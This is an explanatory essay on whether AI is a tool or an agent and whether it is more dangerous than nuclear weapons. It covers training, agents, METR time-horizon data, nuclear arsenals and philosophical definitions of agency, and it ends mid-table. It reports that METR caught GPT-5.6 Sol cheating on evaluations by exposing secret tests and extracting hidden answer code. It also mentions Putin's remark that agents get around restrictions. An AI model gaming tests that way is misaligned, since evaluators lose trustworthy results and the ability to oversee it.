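# Is AI a tool or a potential controller of humanity, and is it more dangerous than the atomic bomb?

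## The two questions and the facts they rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming, planning and answering questions. Most people know it from chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies now also sell AI agents, software in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using programs, files or the internet. As these systems have become more capable, scientists, politicians and the heads of AI companies have argued over how dangerous they are, often comparing them with the atomic bomb.

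People tend to confuse two questions about AI. The first is whether AI is an instrument that people use for their own purposes, or something that acts for itself and might end up ruling them. The second is whether AI is more or less dangerous than nuclear weapons. They are easy to confuse because a bomb cannot decide to go off and an AI system perhaps could. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Harari calls AI an agent and the atom bomb a tool. In a 2023 statement, hundreds of researchers and executives placed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, without addressing whether AI is a tool or an agent.

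Answering one question does not settle the other. The atomic bomb that an American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was a tool with no purposes of its own, yet it had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of that year.

An agent can be harmless. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the video game Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that Astra got further than any earlier AI system before an exploding monster destroyed the chest that held its best equipment. It then grew potatoes for several hours. Astra chose one action after another for days, but the worst it could do was lose a game. How much harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach and how capable it is, and neither follows from its being an agent.

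### How an AI system is made

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, and if it misbehaves, somebody can usually find the line of code responsible. The systems in this debate are neural networks, huge collections of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights.

For a language model, the procedure starts with a large amount of text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The procedure then looks up the word that really came next and computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. If the probability was one in four, the penalty is log 4. The procedure adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced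 the penalty, then moves on to more text. Engineers often convert the average penalty into a figure called perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

This stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers keep adjusting the same weights, partly with examples of the answers they want and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success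 is vague or takes a long time to judge, as in choosing a new direction for research.

OpenAI has published perplexity figures that give some idea of how much each stage of training contributes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The figures are rough because OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to measure on and the models split text into tokens differently.

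Training produces a file of numbers with no list of rules in it. Researchers can trace what some parts of a network do, but nobody can predict from the weights how the model will behave in a new situation. The penalty doesn't show this either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked of OpenAI's graph that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

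So developers find out much of what a model does by running it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated on the same test software. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the secret tests its work had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. No programmer had to tell the model to cheat, though METR thinks the wording of prompts can affect how often it does.

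The cheating is a small example of poor alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system aims at what its developers or users intend. The testers wanted solved tasks, but on those occasions the model tried to get a good score by other means. Superintelligence, another common term in this debate, is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No present system does, but much of the argument is about a future system that might.

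### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, usually called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages its exchange with the computer.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a piece of software crashes. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to a running record. The model then receives the whole record and writes its next action. It might change the file, run a test, and then change the file again because the test failed. This continues until the model writes that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. A person sets the task and sees the outcome, but whether anyone approves the steps in between depends on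 how the operator has set up the scaffold.

The same model can therefore answer questions in a chat window and run hundreds of commands on a company's servers without any change to its weights.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure as the time that humans typically need for tasks which a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the agent on the same tasks several times over and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

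P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't even on every one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

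In early 2025 the horizon of a leading model, OpenAI's o3, was around 110 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new edition of METR's measurements, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

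The one-week estimate is uncertain. In a forum analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor applies to the newest models, an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from about 17 to about 92. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

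METR's tasks also differ from the work people do in their jobs, because they are self-contained and mostly come with a clear test of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. The October figures put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a few hours at most, far short of a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's own newest tests support this for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations, they found none of the designs useful.

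### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can release energy from atomic nuclei in two ways. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split further nuclei. If enough material is packed closely together, this chain reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another to start the reaction. It held about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split.

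In fusion, light nuclei (forms of hydrogen) join together, but only under enormous heat and pressure. A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, therefore uses a fission bomb as its trigger. Radiation from the first explosion crushes and heats a separate charge of fusion fuel. The United States first tested the principle at full scale in 1952. Designers can make the explosion larger almost without limit by adding more fusion fuel.

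Physicists usually put the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The W88, a warhead carried on American submarines, yields about 455 kilotons, or about thirty times as much. It would flatten about ten times the area, because the radius of a given level of blast grows with the cube root of the yield, so thirty times the energy gives a little over three times the radius.

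*World nuclear forces*, by Kristensen and Korda (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest had left service and were waiting to be dismantled. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) gives the breakdown by country.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
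|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These figures are all estimates, and they are getting harder to make because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same totals in a parallel count for the Federation of American Scientists, but put the number of deployed warheads at 3,912. The world total has fallen far from its mid-1980s peak of more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). It is still falling,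 but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and the usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year.

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Several people must act to launch one. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, normally after a hurried conference with military advisers, and no other official has a legal veto. The president proves his identity with a code from a card. Officers at a command centre then send the crews the order in a short encrypted message. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground control post check the message against codes from a safe and turn their keys together. Normally a second crew at another post has to do the same. The missile takes about half an hour to reach the other side of the world, and nobody can call it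 back.

Other states arrange the chain differently. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership, although most accounts say its last link was a few officers in a bunker. People along the chain have sometimes declined to act. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet naval officer named Vasily Arkhipov by most accounts refused to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* emphasizes that throughout the Cold War someone had to give the order, and that people occasionally refused.

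The systems around this chain already use AI. Governments keep the details secret, but Kristensen and Korda say machine learning clearly now helps to develop and run many nuclear command and communication systems. The working assumption is that it mainly predicts maintenance needs, runs training simulators and monitors forces, while people still authorize launches, handle targeting and give advice in a crisis.

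## What it means to call something a tool

When people call AI "just a tool", they can mean any of four things:

1. People made it to serve human purposes.
2. It has no goals of its own.
3. A person makes every decision that matters.
4. People are responsible for what it does.

All four claims are true of a hammer. Somebody made it for driving nails, it has no goals, it moves only when a person swings it, and if it breaks a window, the person who swung it is responsible. Because the four claims are true together of ordinary tools, it is easy to prove one of them about AI and assume that the others follow.

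Something bred or built to serve people can still have goals and make its own decisions. Farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and in many countries the owner is liable if the dog bites someone, but the dog has its own desires and makes many decisions while working far from the farmer. So the fact that companies build AI systems and are legally responsible for them doesn't show that the systems lack goals, or that anyone is deciding what they do.

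ChatGPT calls itself a tool when asked, but Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, thinks the matter is more complicated. He defines a tool partly as something that extends what an actor, usually a person, can do. This definition requires both a thing and an actor, and it is harder to apply when the thing does most of the acting.

### Machines that act without a fresh decision

A machine can kill without a fresh human decision and still have no goals, as a landmine does. A few kilograms of pressure will set off many anti-personnel mines, so once a soldier has armed one and left, it can kill an enemy soldier or, thirty years after the war, a farmer whom nobody decided to kill. Few people would call a landmine an agent, since it doesn't search for targets and would explode just the same under a falling branch. A 1996 international protocol makes each side in a war responsible for the mines it lays, though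 decades later it may be impossible to find out who laid a particular one.

Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is a more elaborate case. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command. By his account, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

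The journalist David Hoffman, who drew partly on Yarynich, reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviet side considered a version without the officers and rejected it. That version could have started a nuclear strike with nobody left alive to order it. It would have had no goals, only a short list of conditions and an instruction to carry out when they were met. The Soviet side was right to be frightened of it, because a machine can be dangerous without having goals.

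An autopilot is much closer to the hammer. It adjusts the controls continually, but it holds the course that the pilot has set, the pilot can disconnect it, and the captain is responsible for the flight. A heat-seeking missile is harder to classify. It detects the heat of an engine and steers towards it, so if the target turns, the missile turns too. The pilot chooses the target but often can't call the missile back. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued that a target-seeking torpedo was itself purposeful. Others would say that the purpose belongs to the person who fired it. They disagree about the word "goal". The missile has a goal if the word means a result that a system steers towards, but not if it means something that the system wants.

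Trading algorithms can cause great damage before people understand what is happening. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new trading software on its servers but missed one, where the update triggered old code. In about 45 minutes the firm made some four million unwanted trades and lost more than 460 million dollars. No one at Knight chose any of those trades, but the firm still bore the loss, and the regulator fined it.

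A programmer who approves every command a coding agent runs makes every decision that matters, at least as long as the programmer understands the commands. An unattended agent is more like Knight's software. People dispute whether such an agent has goals of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests without being asked to, but people had trained it to pursue scores.

| | People made it for a purpose | No goals of its own | A person makes every decision that matters | People are responsible |
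|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes in law, often not in practice |
| Autopilot | Yes | Yes, beyond holding a set course | Mostly | Yes |
| Homing missile | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "goal" | The launch, not the flight | Yes |
| Perimeter | Yes | Yes | A few officers make the last one | Yes, if anyone survives to ask |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "goal" | No | Yes |
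| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the set-up | Yes in law, with disputes over who |

People made everything in the table for a purpose, so the fact that people made AI can't settle an argument about it. The serious disagreement is about goals and decisions, and it began before there were any working computers.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace was writing about originality, but later writers have also used her remark to answer whether people might lose control of such a machine. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* uses her words as a heading and argues that a computer is valuable because it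 can't think and instead stores people's thoughts in a form that a machine can run.

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, replied to Lovelace in 1950 that machines surprised him all the time. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. In a lecture in Manchester the following year, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose people destroy their machines for fear of being ruled by them. Turing didn't explain how this would happen. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at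 strategic moments.

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave more of an argument. In 1952 he still held something like the tool view. He wrote that the danger of machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not an independent will. By 1960 he thought that a machine could escape people's control without having a will of its own. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and the conclusion people drew from it, that they could change a machine's course whenever they liked.

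His best evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives each position a score by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

V = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *f*₁ might be the advantage in pieces and *f*₂ the number of moves available. In the simplest programs, the programmer fixes the weights and the machine plays the move with the highest score, so an opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning program periodically stops to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, then continues with those. Wiener reported that after some hours of this, the checkers program was clearly better than the man who had written it.

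Wiener also warned that a machine may finish its work before people understand what it is doing and can stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, its owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Something similar happened to Knight Capital in 45 minutes.

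The owner of the bottle factory also gave his machine the wrong purpose, a mistake Wiener thought could be fatal in war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the country doesn't survive. Wiener concluded that when people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also doubted that more intelligence would make machines easier to command. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

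Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, thought Wiener was wrong. He published a refutation in *Science* four months later, and Today in Science History reproduces its central passages. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". In his view, it has no will, and apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

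The two men agreed on how the program worked. Samuel had chosen the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, and every move followed from them. He was right that the program added no will of its own, but he could not have written down the final weights in advance, and he could not beat the finished program. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that everything a machine does has a cause in its programming and data, but not in the sense that the programmer knew what would come out. People need that foreknowledge to keep control. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" also concedes more than he seems to have noticed. The owner of the bottle factory wanted to make money, but the instructions he gave led to six months of unsaleable bottles.

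According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers at the time portrayed Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler and Arthur Samuel as his opponent from the industry. Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see how unjustified his fears were. That was a reasonable view of the computers of 1981, since most of them followed rules that people had written. Today's neural networks are much more like Samuel's checkers program, except that training also produces the features, which developers no longer choose.

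### The case for the tool view today

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) gives a philosophical argument for the tool view, in response to Harari's claim that AI is an agent. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it. She argues that machines currently can't do these things, so when a person uses AI, the person is the only agent, acting on the world for their own ends. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaboration needs partners of similar standing, capable of comparable intentions or moral responsibility.

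The definition closely follows the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency, so machines predictably do badly on it. Margaryan asserts that they fail but doesn't go through the evidence. A coding agent that drafts a plan, runs a test and rewrites its code when the test fails shows something that at least resembles forethought and self-correction, and she would need to explain why the resemblance is only superficial. If she is right, AI is not an agent in the way a person is, but that doesn't mean a person makes the decisions that matter. A landmine has no forethought either, yet no person decides when it goes off. Margaryan partly acknowledges this when she writes that AI *should* remain under human control, which is advice that people can fail to follow.

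*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, says much less about minds. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation.

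Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument by separating capability from power. A system may be very good at a task and still have no power over anything, because its power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who quotes their essay at length, identifies this distinction as the essay's answer to the fear of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

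The companion piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long chain of causes between an advance in the laboratory and its effect on society. A company has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organizations and laws have to change, which can take decades. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although its drawbacks are obvious. People can shape the outcome or hold it back at each of these stages. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in institutions and physical access, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design.

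Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that people can control AI without aligning it. A bank doesn't need to know that a cashier is honest if it limits what the cashier can pay out and counts the till every night. They think this kind of control over AI is possible, isn't especially hard, and doesn't require new science.

They say a new breakthrough should no more weaken their case than a disappointing product should strengthen it. Their case would be weaker if organizations removed the limits by giving agents wide access and not checking what the agents do. The premise that risks arise at deployment also looks weaker for agents than for electricity. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating before OpenAI had released it, and a developer who runs an agent on the company's own computers has in effect already deployed it.

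The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within a few years, rejects nearly every step of this argument. Its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption and the claim that control is enough without alignment. The dispute about control matters most to whether AI can be called a tool. The cashier's limits work because the auditor understands the books at least as well as the cashier does. If AI systems came to understand a company's computers better than the staff, the staff might not know which limits were still holding. Wiener raised this worry in 1960. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether it is true.

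### Who answers for what an AI system does

Many people who insist on the word "tool" are mainly worried about blame. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) asks readers to stop saying "AI did this". It argues that particular people design and direct these systems, and that the more independence others attribute to the technology, the more easily those people can shirk responsibility. Margaryan, crediting the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, similarly says that when people talk as if agency had passed to machines, it has really passed to whoever designs and controls them.

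In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay, and the case went to a tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay in February 2024.

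The same case shows that people can be responsible for a system's behaviour without having chosen it, since nobody at Air Canada decided to offer that discount. Roman law made a master liable for wrongs his slave committed, and this did not imply that the slave had no will. Employers today are liable for many of their employees' mistakes. So OpenAI can be fully answerable for an agent even if the agent does things nobody at OpenAI chose or foresaw. Axios also says that AI's only goals are the ones people give it. That is a separate claim about how the systems work, and wanting to hold companies accountable is not evidence for it.

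Calling AI a tool can also excuse the wrong people. If someone breaks a window with a hammer, nobody sues the manufacturer. A developer who says that AI is only a tool may be telling customers that whatever goes wrong is their fault.

Moral blame is harder to assign. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to blame either the maker or the operator for something neither could have predicted. A law can still make someone pay for harm they did not choose, and probably should, because the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to test their systems.

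### Putin and the Vatican

Vladimir Putin called AI an instrument at a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026. He said that as autonomy grows and AI agents arrive, it could become an even more powerful instrument in human hands, for creation or for harm, including in war. RIA Novosti's report, *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026), has "weapon" in its headline where Putin said "instrument", two words that differ by one letter in Russian.

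The rest of Putin's speech fits the hammer comparison less well. He said that agents were growing more "intelligent and cunning", in TASS's translation in *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*, and that they were getting around some restrictions or trying to. He wanted rules to set out which steps agents may not take without a person. Kommersant's *Путин* adds that he said agents were already signing contracts and making payments, and that he proposed liability insurance for developers and for the services that use AI. Putin thus kept responsibility with people, but he treated human decision-making as something Russia still had to secure by law.

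Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) also reports Putin's concern that models trained on foreign values could pass those values on to millions of users without their noticing. An AI tool can therefore serve its maker's purposes better than its user's.

Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that AI was a tool, but one *sui generis*, of its own kind. Whether a knife does good depends only on the person using it, he said, whereas AI can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow, make choices independently of the person to reach the goal. He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that the Vatican published in January 2025, describes AI as a product of human intelligence and assigns moral responsibility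 to human beings alone.

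## What it means to call something an agent

Harari says that AI is an agent and Margaryan says that it isn't, but they use the word differently. The best-known AI textbook defines "agent" so broadly that a thermostat is one. At the other extreme, enactivist philosophers tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves, as Fourie (2026) describes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Two researchers applied enactivist conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents. To think about danger, people need a definition between these extremes that identifies what makes a system hard to control.

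### Sensing, and seeming to want

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 1995, calls something an agent if people can view it as sensing its environment and acting on it. This definition helps an engineer, who has to list what a robot can sense and do. But it also covers thermostats, which sense temperature and switch a heater, and landmines, which sense pressure and explode. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it with six other definitions from computer science, most of them narrower. One from 2023 requires a system to take actions that keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

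The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. People use physics to predict how a stone will fall. They use an alarm clock's design to predict that it will ring at seven, without having to understand its mechanism. Neither method is practical against a chess computer, so its opponent assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, if people can reliably predict a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

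The stance also works on a thermostat (it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 17), but this adds nothing to knowing that the thermostat switches on below 20. The stance makes a coding agent much easier to predict. Someone who knows that the agent is trying to make a test pass can guess that it will open the failing file, without knowing anything about the agent's weights.

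Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects that successful prediction only shows how people model a system, not that the supposed beliefs mean anything to it. That may be right, but people who want to control a machine mostly need to know what it will do.

A worse problem is that the stance also fits things with no aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had tried to make Dennett's idea precise by calling a system an agent if naming an objective shortens the description of its behaviour, as "it plays to win" can replace a long list of chess moves. Kenton and colleagues reply that this method uses only what a system actually does, so it may still count the rock as an agent. It also fails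 for a system with a single yes-or-no choice, because the description is already as short as it can be.

### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defined an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

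Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

P(cheese) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

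If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this will go left. It will also go left if the ice changes so that *p* is 0.25 while the cheese stays in its original place. A clockwork mouse that always runs right does as well as the live one at first, but keeps running right after either change. The procedure treats *p*, *q* and the mouse's rule as "mechanisms", and an experimenter looks for agents by changing one mechanism and checking whether another changes in response.

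A thermostat fails the test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on at 17 degrees and leave it on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

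**A homing missile** is harder to judge because it responds when its target turns. But the turn changes what the missile senses, while the causal test is about what its actions do. Suppose a mechanic crosses the connections to the fins, so that a command to steer left turns the missile right. A simple missile would steer away from the target, then steer harder the wrong way as it drifted further off, so it fails the test as the thermostat does. Engineers have built flight controls that measure how an aircraft responds and adjust after damage, and a missile with similar controls could pass, at least for steering.

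A coding agent seems to pass the test easily. Suppose an administrator has changed a company's system so that the usual command for saving work now discards it. An agent that runs the command and then checks the file will find its changes missing, and a competent one will look for another way to save them. Unlike a thermostat, it can also respond to a warning from the user by avoiding the command altogether.

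A coding agent's weights don't change while it works, which complicates the question of whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it can no longer adapt, although they count the training process as an agent. On a strict reading, a coding agent is a fixed rule for turning the record so far into the next action, and only the record changes during a session. On a looser reading, the rule it follows in the second half of the session differs from the one it followed in the first. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The verdict on a system can therefore depend on whether it is drawn with mechanism variables. The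 paper also describes their procedure as theoretical rather than usable in practice.

The looser reading is better for questions of control, because a coding agent may take another route to its goal when someone blocks the first, even if its weights are frozen. The causal test may not give a unique answer, but it correctly identifies an agent as something that selects its actions for their effects and would act differently if those effects changed.

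### Agency by degrees

Since borderline cases like these are common, many researchers have stopped asking for a yes or no. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency at all. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without being told how;
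- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if built to achieve some measurable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, including choosing which papers mattered. By contrast, they say that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product.

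Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, graded on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so a slight influence over physical things can rank as high as total control of a simulation. *Goal complexity* runs from a single goal the system pursues directly to goals it generates for itself. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do.

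They graded AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A chess program would get much the same marks. They also graded the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, one of Waymo's driverless cars, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which had access to tools. Claude was the closest of these to a coding agent.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program (as AlphaGo) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
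| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

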